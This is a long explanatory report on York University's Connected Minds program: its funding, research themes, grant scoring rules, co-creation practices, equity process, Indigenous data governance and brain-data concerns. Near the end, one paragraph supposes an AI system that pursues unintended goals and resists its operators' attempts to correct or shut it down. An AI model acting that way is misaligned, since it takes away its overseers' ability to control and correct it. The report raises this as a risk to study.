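# Connected Minds at York University: how its research themes link neuroscience, AI and society

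## What Connected Minds is and what its themes, pillars and goals say

Connected Minds: Neural and Machine Systems for a Healthy, Just Society is a seven-year Canadian research program on what happens to people and societies as intelligent machines become part of ordinary life. York University in Toronto leads it, and Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, is the institutional partner. Its members include neuroscientists, engineers, lawyers, health researchers and artists. Most published descriptions of the program come from the two universities or the program itself, so its aims are easier to establish than its effects.

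York University (2023) announced on April 28, 2023 that Connected Minds would receive $105.7 million from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF), a federal fund that pays for large research programs at Canadian universities. York's share is $82.8 million and Queen's share is $22.8 million, both rounded. York values the whole program at $318.4 million. The remaining amount, almost $213 million, comes largely from partner organizations, municipal governments and collaborating institutions, and it includes in-kind contributions, meaning goods, property or services in place of cash. The City of Vaughan, just north of Toronto, contributed land worth $36 million, according to a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, *York University leads groundbreaking research to ensure technology revolution leaves no one behind* (2023).

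York also set targets of 35 faculty hires and 385 trainees. Queen's committed to nine tenure-track positions, 50 graduate trainees and 27 postdoctoral fellows, according to *Connected Minds project seeks to guide responsible tech innovation* (Queen's Gazette, 2023). In its 2025 impact report, Connected Minds counted 270 academic members, 73 trainees and more than 50 partners and collaborators, and profiled 20 "research enhanced hires". The trainee figure may cover only one moment, so it is a poor measure of progress toward 385. By July 2026, Connected Minds had more than 300 member scholars and more than 90 partners and collaborators, according to York University (2026).

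### The techno-social collective and the program's goals

The program's central term is "techno-social collective". The award's public abstract, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Connected Minds*, defines it as a collective of humans and intelligent artificial agents, and describes the world as moving toward one. City traffic is an everyday example. When thousands of drivers take the quickest route a navigation app recommends, a quiet side street fills up, and the app responds to the delay by sending the next drivers elsewhere. The drivers and the software react to each other, and the resulting traffic also affects people who live on the street, including those who don't use the app.

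Connected Minds lists three long-term goals on its main page and expects everything it funds to contribute to them. The first is to understand how the interplay of humans and intelligent technologies produces "unexpected, emergent properties" in communities and whole societies. The second is to predict how new technologies will disrupt the techno-social collective, and the third is to use those predictions to drive new research and technology. In the traffic example, researchers would explain why congestion moves to side streets, forecast what a fleet of driverless taxis would do to those streets, and use the forecast to design a routing system. In *Our Purpose*, Connected Minds words the third goal slightly differently, saying that researchers "co-create" the new work, which means that the people it affects help to shape it.

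In addition to its three goals, Connected Minds has three research themes and three "pillars" of expertise. The goals, themes and pillars do not correspond one to one.

| List | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pillars | Kinds of expertise | Society; Neuroscience and Behaviour; Intelligent Technologies |
| Research themes | Lines of work | I. Co-creating research for societal needs and impact; II. Fundamentals of social interaction; III. Developing ethical and responsible technologies |
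| Long-term goals | What the work is for | Understand emergent properties; predict disruption; use the predictions to guide research and technology |

One project that York proposed in 2023 would examine how human brain function changes when people interact with AI and when they interact with each other. It would need expertise from the neuroscience and technology pillars, fall under the theme on social interaction, and serve the goal of understanding. Adding a legal scholar to the team would bring in the society pillar without changing the theme.

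The federal abstract also lists four "strategic goals": research excellence, recruiting and keeping talent, more knowledge mobilization and commercialization, and the success of Indigenous Peoples and other equity-deserving groups (the Canadian policy term for groups that face barriers to equal participation). These goals describe how the award should benefit the universities and those groups, unlike the long-term goals, which are about what researchers should find out and make.

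### Changes in the themes and an error in the pillars

The three themes have kept their structure since 2023, but some of the wording has changed. In the abstract published by the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, Theme I was about "societal needs and predicted impact"; its current title has only "impact", and prediction is now a separate long-term goal. Theme III was "designing and developing socially responsible technologies" and is now "Developing Ethical and Responsible Technologies". The loss of "socially" is harder to interpret, because "responsible" on its own could cover product safety or legal compliance as well as effects on communities. The description under the title still includes technologies for "a healthy, just society".

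A smaller edit, from validating the program's work to scaling it, may matter more. On its model page, as it stood on October 27, 2026, Connected Minds committed to advocating for policies that support ethical technology and to "validate our work on a global scale". On the main page, as it stood on November 25, it commits to advocating for ethical policies that "support and scale our work globally". Validating work means checking that it holds up elsewhere, and a program can spread its work without doing that.

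The main page also appears to contain an editing error. It describes all three pillars with nearly the same list of fields: social sciences, humanities, arts, Indigenous studies, education, policy and law. The list for Neuroscience and Behaviour omits neuroscience and the list for Intelligent Technologies omits computer science, so taken literally, the page has no pillar for specialists in vision or robotics.

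The model page and the Connected Minds membership page give the same definitions. Neuroscience and Behaviour covers human neuroscience and the related behavioural and clinical sciences, from perception, attention and memory to psychiatry and neurology. It also allows work on other species as models of the human brain. Intelligent Technologies covers computer science, engineering and the sciences behind technologies that interact with people. Examples include AI, network science, robotics, large language models, virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces.

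Even in these versions, the pillars overlap. Engineering appears under both Society and Intelligent Technologies, and rehabilitation sciences are under Society while rehabilitation therapy is under Neuroscience and Behaviour. The program requires grant holders to work with someone from a different pillar, but because of this overlap, two people in closely related fields could technically meet that requirement.

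### Social interaction, from cells to societies

Theme II, "Fundamentals of Social Interaction: Neural, Algorithmic, and Social Networks", is meant to connect neuroscience and AI. "Social interaction" has a much broader meaning here than in everyday speech. On its model page, Connected Minds describes a range from "the smallest cellular and algorithmic processes" in individual behaviour to complete social networks of humans and machines. At the smallest scale, a neuron fires or stays silent depending on signals from other neurons, and an algorithm changes its output when its data change. At a larger scale, a person decides whether to trust a suggestion on a screen. At a larger scale still, many people and machines adjust to one another.

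These levels can all be studied as networks. Gunnar Blohm, the computational neuroscientist who leads the Queen's side of the program, told the Queen's Gazette that the emerging behaviours of networks are a particular interest, whether the networks link neurons in a brain, people, or people and devices. In each case, many units respond to their neighbours and together produce behaviour that no single unit produces alone.

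An "emergent property" is a feature of a whole that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part has by itself. For example, a traffic jam can creep backward along a highway while every car in it moves forward. Taking apart one car or scanning its driver's brain would not explain the jam.

Researchers outside the program have made the same argument about mixed groups of people and machines. *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, draws on high-frequency trading, a social media platform, an open-collaboration community and a discussion forum. It mainly argues that collective outcomes in such networks "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone". *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) adds a reason: how well a mixed group pursues its goal depends on how its members are connected, what each contributes and how information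 moves among them, none of which is visible in a single member.

One of its examples is trading algorithms, which can make a market volatile when their trades are correlated, even if each one follows a sensible rule. Another is a clinical team, which can develop diagnostic blind spots when its members are wrong about which of them, human or machine, is responsible for which judgment. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal that problem, and neither would studying how one doctor's brain processes an image.

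Even small combinations of people and AI can produce surprising results, so their performance has to be measured directly. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

These findings support the part of Theme II about groups better than the part about the brain. They concern behaviour in teams, markets and online communities, and required no neural recordings. If outcomes depend mostly on the connections between agents, studying each agent in more detail might add little. The argument for including the brain therefore has to rest on a narrower claim, that people may attend to, trust or learn from a machine differently than they would another person, and that this would change what they pass on to everyone else. York's proposed comparison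 of brain function with AI and with human partners could test the first part of that claim. In describing Theme II, the program assumes that a difference in one brain leads to a difference in a community, but this is an empirical question.

Connected Minds has at least sought out specialists in collective behaviour. According to its impact report, it began an initiative called "Collaborative Technology & Emergent Behaviour" in November 2023 with a University of Konstanz research centre in that field, and the partners signed agreements in 2024 on exchanging researchers.

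### Prediction and the Collingridge dilemma

The long-term goals are to understand, then predict, then build. Doug Crawford, the neuroscientist who was the program's first scientific director, used similar terms at its launch. He told York University that predicting the impacts of technology and steering toward good ones requires research and community engagement on a scale only a large program can reach.

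An old objection to plans of this kind comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote the other half of his argument: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes the two halves as an early knowledge problem and a late power problem.

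Emergent properties make the dilemma worse. An effect that appears only when a hundred thousand people use a system will not show up in a trial with forty. Researchers who first try to understand the collective effect, then predict, then design may finish after habits, laws and investments have formed around the technology. This objection applies to any attempt to steer technology by forecasting its effects, and Collingridge made it four decades before Connected Minds existed.

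One reply is to use experiments to predict earlier. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose putting participants into controlled simulations of technologies that do not exist yet and measuring what they do. They quote science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's view that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Their main example is their research on driverless cars, which they began publishing in 2016, before such cars were available. Participants, as citizens, wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but as consumers they wanted the cars to protect the passengers. The researchers' Moral Machine experiment collected more than 40 million decisions worldwide, and they credit this line of work with informing policy recommendations and later legislation.

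It is a success, but it comes closer to predicting individuals' choices about a technology than the technology's effects on society. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of larger effects, such as changes in land use and commuting, depend heavily on the assumptions in the simulations, and that attitudes are more feasible to study. They also warn that people today may not represent the users of a future technology well. So the method is weakest for communities and whole societies, which are the focus of Connected Minds' goals.

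Collingridge's own reply is better because it relies less on foresight. Genus and Stirling explain that he advised people to favour reversible decisions by moving in small steps, keeping several technical options open, and preferring technologies whose failures come to light quickly and cost little to fix. The drawback is that many small, flexible systems give up the economies of scale of a few large ones. Genus and Stirling also note that in responsible innovation, anticipation means exploring possibilities, not making predictions. On this view, the program's three goals would work best as a loop in which researchers build something small, watch what people do with it, and correct their forecast before building more.

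Some of the program's practice already addresses social questions early in design, whatever the order of its goals. *Where Ideas Meet Practice*, Connected Minds' account of its 2026 research retreat, stresses the influence of early design decisions, such as the choice of data and evaluation metrics. Clinical and community partners who join at that stage can question and redirect assumptions before they become embedded. In 2023, Pina D'Agostino, a law professor who later became the program's scientific director, told Times Higher Education that the aim was to make technologies and frameworks socially responsible "before they are disseminated in society".

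That is a good answer for prototypes that the program's own researchers design and can still change, but a much weaker one for chatbots, trading systems and social media platforms, which companies build and which were in wide use before the program began. Those systems already have the late power problem, and the program can influence them mainly through policy. According to York University, the program began a 16-month pilot in July 2026 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, to design governance frameworks for AI and neurotechnology.

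## How the grant rules make disciplines work together

Connected Minds has much more control over the research it funds than over commercial AI. It says that most of its funding programs, including all research grants and training awards, require academics to work across disciplines and with other sectors. Putting a neuroscientist and a lawyer on the same application is easier than getting them to influence each other's work. The grant rules strictly require mixed teams, but mostly leave it to reviewers to judge how deep the collaboration is.

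### Co-creation and its two dimensions

The program calls the deeper kind of collaboration "co-creation". Researchers work directly with the people an issue affects to define the problem, design and test ideas, and evaluate the results. The term also covers academics from different disciplines working together as equals.

*Co-Creation Guide* (Charette, Mullin and colleagues, 2026), the program's handbook, divides co-creation into two dimensions. In "epistemic" co-creation, formerly called "horizontal", people from different disciplines or with direct experience of an issue help decide what the problem is, how to interpret the evidence and which outcomes matter. In "application-oriented" co-creation, formerly called "vertical", researchers and developers work with users to test and refine a product. Every Connected Minds project must include epistemic co-creation, and projects that put research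 to practical use must include both.

One of the guide's case studies illustrates the difference. James Wright studied the design and use of care robots in Japan between 2013 and 2017 and found that many engineers treated care as a series of simple, repeatable tasks. When care workers led stretching exercises, they were also building trust and rapport with residents, which the engineers treated as incidental. User testing could have made an exercise robot easier to see and follow. But to learn that the exercise was partly social, the engineers probably needed to decide what the robot was for together with care workers.

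Partners also take part in evaluation. Connected Minds' *Co-Creation Toolkit Step 2* (2025) advises teams to define "successful" and "ethical" research at the start and later judge the project by those definitions. During the project, partners assess the collaboration, including whether they feel heard. The toolkit also recommends a written agreement on roles, budget and how to handle conflict. It tells teams to let partners get to know one another's values and constraints before settling on a research question, which is difficult for grant applicants because they have to give the question on the application form first.

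### Applying for a Seed Grant

A Seed Grant pays up to $75,000 over two years for a new collaboration and is meant to produce pilot data that will help the team win larger grants elsewhere. Under the Spring 2026 rules, the principal investigator must have at least one co-investigator who is a Connected Minds member from a different pillar. The team also needs at least one partner from outside York and Queen's. Members at either university can lead a project, whereas in the Spring 2025 call Queen's members could join only as co-investigators.

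These requirements are fairly easy to meet. The outside partner can be another university, so a team could consist entirely of academics. Two pillars are enough, and one sample project in the 2026 call, on how AI recommendation systems affect attention and well-being, lists cognitive scientists, mental health researchers and sociologists but no computer scientists.

Applicants first submit a notice of intent, which includes a 500-word abstract, a 350-word impact statement and the team members' names. A review sub-committee checks that each notice is eligible and scores it, giving equal weight to how well it fits the program's mandate and goals and how clear and specific its impact statement is. Neither criterion directly measures how well the disciplines fit together. Connected Minds then invites roughly 8 to 12 teams to submit full applications.

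It is unclear how many invited teams win. The Seed Grant rules describe one call a year with six to eight awards, while Connected Minds' overview of funding opportunities describes two calls a year with an average of three awards each. The yearly totals are similar, but at least half of the invited teams would succeed under the first description, compared with 25% to 38% under the second. If the higher success rate is right, much of the selection may happen at the notice stage, before anyone scores interdisciplinarity.

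In the full application, applicants can write up to 350 words on each of the program's three long-term goals. A project needs to advance only one goal, but the application must address all three. For example, an engineer designing a better navigation app would be working on the third goal, using predictions to guide technology. The engineer must also explain what is already known about how such apps shift traffic and how a new one might disrupt a neighbourhood. A team doing basic research must explain how its findings could later support prediction and design.

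This may be the most effective part of the form, because the engineer will struggle to answer the first two questions without reading social research or asking someone who has. It also builds in the sequence that Collingridge's dilemma makes risky. Under the rules, researchers should generally understand first, then predict, and "only then, finally" develop better technologies, although a team can start with the technology if earlier work has covered the other steps.

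By comparison, applicants get only 250 words to describe the project's interdisciplinarity, co-creation and knowledge mobilization (getting findings to people who can use them). In 2026, the program began asking them to explain why co-creation is essential to the project and what role each partner will play. Every co-investigator and partner must also sign a statement that includes the words "I have contributed to its development". This makes it a little harder to add someone as a formality, but a person who commented on one draft could sign the statement honestly.

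Three members of the sub-committee score each full application independently. The sub-committee then meets to discuss the scores before members submit final ones. Staff may adjust the ranking under an equity policy before it goes to the program's Leadership Committee for final approval. The sub-committee can consult outside reviewers if it lacks expertise, but the Seed Grant rules don't require the three scorers to come from different pillars.

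### What the scoring rewards

The final score has six parts. The two applications in this table are invented, to show how the weights can work in practice.

| Criterion | Maximum | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and originality | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Feasibility and merit | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Interdisciplinarity, co-creation and knowledge mobilization | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Potential return on investment | 15 | 15 | 10 |
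| Team and partnership | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Equity and diversity | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **85** | **83** |

The eligibility rule puts a second discipline on the team, but an application can still score well if that discipline does little to shape the work. In a hypothetical Application A, a machine-learning researcher's co-investigator is a psychologist who will do little more than check a questionnaire. In Application B, the two have designed the whole experiment together, but the method has gaps and the prospects for later funding are weaker. A would beat B by two points, although B is far more integrated.

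This result may be right. B lost ten points on quality, and a badly designed study is of little use however many disciplines contribute. A funder that cares about both could set a minimum score for each. If applications needed at least 10 of the 20 points for interdisciplinarity and co-creation, A would fail, and B would still have to compete on quality. The published criteria include no such minimum.

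Reviewers use the 20 points to judge integration, planning with partners, and the potential effect on clinical practice or commercial products, but the rules don't say how to divide the points among these. A medical device project with an enthusiastic hospital partner could therefore earn a respectable score here even if its team barely crosses disciplines.

### From Team Grants to the Transformative Futures Grant

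Connected Minds requires more of applicants for its large grants. For the first round of Team Grants, it required investigators from all three pillars and at least two outside partners from different sectors, such as a company and a community group. It awarded five teams up to $1.5 million each in that round, according to York University's *Connected Minds awards $7.5M in grants to advance technology* (2025).

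The timetable also gave those partners a chance to influence the proposal. Notices of intent were due on May 3, 2024, and full applications on December 2. Between those dates, each invited team had to hold at least one co-creation workshop, open to the rest of the program and its partners. A team could spend up to $10,000 of program money on planning, and this amount came out of its eventual grant. The Seed Grant rules have no such planning stage, so the larger grant was closer to the toolkit's advice to get to know partners before settling on a research question.

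Claire Davies, who leads one of the five teams, sees a practical need for this. In Queen's University's *Co-Creation Stories*, Davies says that "ninety percent of engineering is designing" and that people neglect to talk to clients while designing. Davies's team is developing communication technology for the workplace and used program funding to hold workshops with people who have speech impairments.

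Reviewers of Team Grants also had more reason to look for integration and were better equipped to recognize it. Interdisciplinarity counted toward the scores for research quality (30%) and team suitability (15%), and co-creation and knowledge mobilization had a separate 15%. The review panel included one person from neuroscience or the life sciences, one from AI or technology, and one from the arts or humanities, so its members could tell whether a proposal made substantial use of their fields. At least two outside reviewers joined them for the full application.

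The Transformative Futures Grant has since replaced the Team Grant. Its total budget is smaller, up to $6 million for this second call, but Connected Minds still requires teams to include all three pillars and two outside partners from different sectors. Teams first submit an expression of interest, which reviewers rate red, yellow or green. Later stages include a pilot year, annual reviews and final reporting in late 2029, near the end of the seven-year program.

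The program also held a Co-Creation Day for projects at an early stage of this grant. According to Connected Minds, more than 50 people discussed ten of the projects in small groups, and the teams then responded to the feedback in front of everyone. Under the Team Grant, each team organized its own workshop, so this event made it easier to compare projects and suggest how ideas from one could be used in another. Connected Minds says moving between the pillars opened directions that a single field could not have, but it doesn't give an example of a project that changed direction.

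A day of discussion can improve a plan without showing whether the collaboration works. Team Grant reviewers had to judge that mostly from a proposal. The program could use the teams' annual progress reports to ask what has happened since, such as whether a legal scholar's objections changed the prototype.

Annual reports can also pressure teams to show results early. Charette and colleagues warn that funding timelines can reward quick outputs over sustained learning. A team working with a community that has good reason to distrust researchers might spend most of its first year building a relationship, and look unproductive next to a team that built a demo with people it already knew. How the program evaluates such reports will matter more than the requirement to submit them.

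### Mixed teams and integrated work

The program's handbook gives several reasons why a mixed team may fail to produce integrated work. Charette and colleagues describe "tokenism", where participants have no authority over decisions, and "parochialism", where a team frames its problem too narrowly around one discipline. Their example of tokenism is Sidewalk Toronto, a plan by Google's Sidewalk Labs for a sensor-filled district on the city's waterfront. Residents attended public forums but had few ways to influence the main decisions about governance and data ownership, and the company withdrew in May 2020. A co-investigator who attends every meeting but has no say over a project's design is in much the same position as those residents.

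Universities can also discourage integration through the way they reward staff. According to Charette and colleagues, institutions may continue to favour publications within a discipline over the results of collaboration. A researcher who wants to write a joint paper with a sociologist may still decide that two papers in a neuroscience journal are better for promotion, and a $75,000 grant is unlikely to change that.

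Several of these difficulties came up at the program's third annual research retreat, a two-day event at York in 2026. Michelle Charette presented the co-creation guide, which is based on a review of 245 peer-reviewed texts. Connected Minds reports that participants discussed institutional policies that don't align, communities' expectation of control over their own knowledge, and how to keep a project going beyond one funding cycle. Around the same time, on March 1, cognitive neuroscientist Shayna Rosenbaum succeeded Pina D'Agostino as scientific director.

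Some of the projects presented there offer better evidence than a list of team members would, because they include claims of influence, which co-creation is supposed to produce. An epilepsy organization's feedback influenced the design and testing of a wearable brain monitor, and older adults, caregivers and clinicians affected how another team makes its decisions. But Connected Minds chose the examples and doesn't say what the epilepsy group asked for or what the engineers changed. Most of the examples also involve users and clinicians shaping a technology, so they are weaker evidence that neuroscientists and social scientists changed each other's research.

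Team members' descriptions vary in the same way. In a promotional series by Connected Minds, Davies, who also works on the brain monitor, says "a spectrum of different people" is involved in its design, which describes a mixed team. Vincent DePaul, who co-leads the project with older adults, says its co-creation begins with identifying "the problems they feel need to be solved". This is closer to epistemic co-creation, because the older adults are helping to set the question.

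The program already collects data that could support a more systematic test. Principal investigators must report on their previous five years of research, then report every year until the program ends. Connected Minds could compare the two periods to see whether investigators publish more often with people from other pillars. It would also need data on unsuccessful applicants, since people who apply for these grants may already be collaborating more each year. Because co-authors may barely have spoken, someone would also have to read the joint papers to judge whether the second discipline had changed the question, method or interpretation.

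## How social responsibility, equity and neurotechnology are defined and checked

A well-integrated team can still build something harmful. For example, engineers, psychologists and lawyers might design a headband that reads truck drivers' brain signals and wakes them when they get drowsy, but an employer could use the recordings to decide whom to dismiss. Connected Minds tries to catch such problems through questions on its grant forms, and it gives an Indigenous body a veto over some projects. It also works on policy for brain data, which people the researchers never meet may use in harmful ways.

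### Definitions without a measure

Connected Minds defines socially responsible research in its Seed Grant rules as work that puts ethical principles first while developing and using new programs, processes, technologies and "ways of knowing and doing". Researchers must consider the possible effects on individuals, communities and societies. They must respect "both individual and collective human rights", align the work with human values, and contribute to a sustainable and inclusive future.

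This is a reasonable list of things to think about, but it settles few disagreements. For example, a driver may value privacy most while everyone else on the highway cares more about safety, and both are human values. The most distinctive part is the reference to collective rights, because research ethics usually starts from individual consent.

The program's full title also includes the phrase "a healthy, just society", but neither its main pages nor its grant rules define "healthy" or "just" in measurable terms. Seed Grant applicants must describe their project's impact on one of three national priorities. One is "Healthy Canadians", which means better health and wellness at every stage of life, with no unit or baseline. Reviewers also consider whether a project will improve the program's key performance indicators. The objectives listed in the rules are mostly about partnerships, interdisciplinary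 work and international recognition, and a program could do well on those without improving health or fairness.

Imposing one definition of justice on every project would fit poorly with co-creation, in which partners help decide what counts as success. Each team could still measure its own project. For example, drivers and researchers might agree to track crashes, compare false alarms across groups of drivers, and count how many drivers an employer penalized for refusing the headband. Connected Minds could then report how many teams met the standards they had set with their partners.

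### The Social Impact Assessment

Seed Grant applicants who plan to develop new technology must complete a Social Impact Assessment. It has five parts of up to 500 words each. That allows 2,500 words in total, compared with about 3,300 for all the other written answers in the full application.

| Part | What applicants must explain | A question it raises about the headband |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | How the work will benefit society, and how the team will monitor and reduce harm | Could employers punish drivers for their readings? |
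| Diverse perspectives | How the team will meet the needs of different populations and prevent bias | Do the electrodes work through thick or braided hair? |
| Environmental impact | How the team will predict, analyze and reduce environmental harm | What happens to the old batteries? |
| Trust and public acceptance | How the team will engage the public, address concerns and stay transparent | Will drivers hear about the tests that failed? |
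| Intellectual property and traditional knowledge | Whose rights the technology affects, and which data governance framework applies | Who controls a recording of a driver's brain? |

Under the last heading, teams must also address Indigenous rights to traditional knowledge, cultural heritage and customs where these apply.

The part on trust is weak because it requires applicants to show how they will "gain public acceptance", but people sometimes accept harmful products and can have good reasons to reject useful ones. If drivers don't want the headband because they expect their employer to misuse it, a better information campaign is the wrong response. None of the five parts requires a team to say what would make it abandon the technology.

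The assessment also doesn't cover projects that study existing products. For example, a team could study how a commercial chatbot keeps teenagers talking without completing the assessment, even though the findings could help the company make the chatbot harder to stop using. The team would still need approval from a research ethics board before receiving the money, but such boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and the teenagers most affected might never take part in one.

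None of the six published scoring criteria mentions the assessment. Applicants must show that they have "adequately addressed" its questions, which sounds like a condition of funding, but the rules set no pass mark and no consequence for a poor answer. Reviewers could consider it under research quality, which includes a project's potential impact on society, or give it very little thought. A pass-or-fail judgment would probably work better than extra points, which might go to whoever writes most fluently about responsibility. Teams must also show that they have adequately addressed the questions when the program reviews funded projects, so reviewers could check then whether a team kept its promises.

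Commercial pressure makes this more important. Connected Minds offers prototyping grants for products that balance "commercial viability and social responsibility". According to the Queen's Gazette, the Queen's team expects socially responsible technologies to become more attractive commercially. That may often be true, but a trucking company might pay more for a headband that reports drowsy drivers by name than for one that only wakes them up. The designers would then have to choose between the more profitable product and the more responsible one.

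### Equity in the questions and in the ranking

Equity has a firmer place in the selection than social responsibility. All Seed Grant applicants must say whether their study addresses sex, gender and other kinds of diversity, such as disability and poverty, and can answer "no" if they explain why. They must also describe how the research affects underrepresented groups. Reviewers score equity as its own criterion and consider efforts to diversify the team under a separate one.

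Applicants' identities can also affect the ranking, through the program's Affirmative Action Selection Process. According to the Connected Minds self-identification survey, reviewers judge merit first. Applications they rate "Exceptional" go forward automatically, and the process applies to the others they consider fundable. The process's priorities follow York's representation goals and the makeup of the applicant pool. Applicants can decline to identify themselves, and they can opt out of the process in each call. Only the program director, operations manager and equity specialist can see individual survey answers.

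Under these rules, the process shouldn't lead to funding for an application that reviewers have judged unfundable. It could still decide the outcome for many others, because the program makes few Seed Grant awards and publishes no limit on how far an application can move in the ranking. Staff also apply the process earlier, to the ranked notices of intent, so it can affect who gets to submit a full application.

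The House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research has been studying how federal funding criteria, including ones like these, affect research excellence (*Evidence*, 2026). In October 2025, it ordered the three main federal research agencies to produce documents for the study. Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois member, said the aim was to give researchers secure access to detailed data, and that a number of researchers wanted unsuccessful applications included to avoid bias. The committee withdrew the order on March 12, 2026, because translating so many documents was difficult.

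The case against equity criteria is that public money should go to the best research, whoever proposes it. If staff move one fundable application above another because of the applicants' identities, a project with a higher score may lose. Written equity questions can also reward people who know the expected vocabulary. However, a score may already reflect unfairness. A researcher who lost early grants because of bias will have fewer publications to show the next panel, so leaving the ranking alone would perpetuate that bias. The secretariat that sets equity requirements for CFREF expects funded programs to show "exceptional leadership" in making research more equitable, so Connected Minds couldn't easily stop addressing equity.

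Asking about a study's content is easier to defend than adjusting rankings for applicants' identity. If a team tests the headband only on men and it then misses drowsiness in women, the research is worse by any standard. The case for adjusting a ranking depends much more on whether reviewers underrate applicants from particular groups. Alejandro Adem, president of the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, told the committee that his agency publishes success rates broken down by variables including "status or identity". Researchers can't use those rates to separate bias from differences in experience or field. They would need the kind of detailed data the committee had requested.

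Connected Minds could add a little evidence by publishing how often its process changes a result. It withholds percentages when fewer than ten people identify with a group, so it would need to combine several years of awards to report anything useful.

### Indigenous authority over projects and data

When Connected Minds announced its first six Seed Grants in 2024, it said the program reserves at least 20% of awards for "Indigenous-led or community-guided projects". With six awards, that means at least two. The announcement doesn't define "community-guided", so how much the promise guarantees depends on which projects the program counts. The Spring 2026 rules mention Indigenous-specific funding but give no percentage.

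The Indigenous Advisory Circle, whose members include Elders, Knowledge Keepers, young people and scholars, has more definite power. It reviews every Seed Grant project that addresses Indigeneity, at both the notice of intent and full application stages, and can veto projects related to Indigenous research. This veto is the strongest check in the Seed Grant rules because it lets people outside a research team stop its project. Disabled people and patients can be partners on a project, but they have no comparable body with a veto.

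Even so, the veto can miss some relevant research. A team might train a general language model on text that includes Indigenous stories without describing the project as Indigenous research. Canada also has more than 600 First Nations, as well as Inuit and Métis communities, and the Circle's approval can't replace the consent of the community a project affects.

An Indigenous research ethics board conducts a second review of any York research involving Indigenous Peoples and can approve it, reject it or require changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Indigenous scholars at York University lead efforts to decolonize research*. Six of the board's 13 members come from outside the university.

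Both bodies are relevant to Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities, lands and knowledge. Ordinary privacy rules usually deal with individuals. An Elder might agree to record a story for a language class, and the school might post it online. A company could then train an AI model on the recording without bypassing a password or exposing private details. But the story may belong to the community, which never agreed to this use, and taking the recording off the website wouldn't undo the training.

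*Data as Relation* (2026), Connected Minds' account of a workshop on Wabanaki teachings led by Daisy Peter-Paul and Julianna Peter-Paul, similarly argues that people's access to information doesn't mean they should be free to use or share it. AI makes this more urgent because it can collect and reproduce knowledge on a huge scale, outside the culture that gives it meaning.

According to Connected Minds, speakers on a panel at its 2025 conference asked what technology would look like if people based it on community values from the start, instead of fitting those values into existing systems. The panel included members of Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research program that designs AI this way. Researchers who take this approach begin with the community's rules about knowledge and then turn to the dataset, and some datasets may never be created.

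### AI risks and the 2026 priorities

Indigenous data sovereignty was one of three priority areas for Seed Grants in spring 2026. Another was the effect of AI and other emerging technologies on thinking and behaviour. Suggested topics included attention, memory and mental fatigue, and whether people who rely on algorithms lose some of their judgment or sense of responsibility. Projects outside the priority areas could still compete, but Connected Minds favoured projects that were within them, were led by early-career researchers or had a clear path to influencing policy.

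The remaining priority was the governance of "dual-use" technologies, which are developed for civilian purposes but can also be used in security or other sensitive settings. For instance, an army could put the drowsiness headband on soldiers, and police could try it on a suspect during questioning. The program says it doesn't intend this priority to promote "harmful or militarized applications". The subject may soon come up more often at Canadian universities. Paul Hébert, president of the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, told the parliamentary committee in March that his agency was exploring defence-related missions with its federal counterparts.

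Most of the AI risks that Connected Minds names are risks to people who use AI or are affected by it. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund abstract refers broadly to "unexpected or harmful societal consequences", especially for equity-deserving communities. At the 2025 conference, speakers on large language models discussed bias, misinformation and the silencing of minority voices, and Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto discussed the risks of relying too heavily on AI for emotional support.

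These documents don't name loss of human control over AI, the danger that a system could pursue goals its operators never intended and resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down. The closest topic in the Seed Grant call is "Human Agency and Decision-Making", which is about people's reliance on automated systems. The two can overlap. If hospital staff can no longer schedule surgery without software, managers will find it hard to turn the software off, even if it has no goals of its own. A team could study this under the current priorities. But a program that aims to predict how technology will disrupt society should also consider the larger danger, even if it leaves most of the technical work to specialists.

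A new competition slightly widens the program's AI research. In October 2026, Connected Minds and IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research group that CFREF also supports, launched Responsible Intelligence for Society and Ethics (RISE). IVADO (2026) says the competition will fund up to three one-year projects, with up to $125,000 each. Per year, that is more than three times the maximum Seed Grant. Each team must include researchers from both networks, and the organizers plan to announce the winners on March 15, 2027.

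One grant is for "Neuro-AI", which includes algorithms based on knowledge of the brain, models built from neural data, and systems that learn from human cognition. Another is for AI ethics, including fairness, transparency, accessibility and governance. The third can be in either area but must have a substantial Indigenous focus or an Indigenous lead or co-lead. Separate streams make it easier to fund a specialist in each subject, but they could also encourage the Neuro-AI team to leave ethics to the AI ethics team, even though a system that learns from brain recordings needs a plan for handling them from the start.

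### Brain data and the limits of consent

Many consumer brain devices use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity from the brain. Software looks for patterns in these signals to estimate something about the wearer, such as drowsiness. An accurate estimate may reveal something the wearer wanted to keep private, and a judge or employer may believe a wrong one because it seems to come straight from the brain.

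Indian police have used a brain-wave test on suspects since the 2000s. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes how a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the person experienced the events. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled on a related brain-wave test, along with polygraphs and "truth serum" interviews. It found that forcing people to take these tests violated their protection against self-incrimination, and that courts could not admit the results as evidence on their own. People can still consent to testing, and some suspects request it, hoping to clear their names. This may make refusal by others start to look like a sign of guilt.

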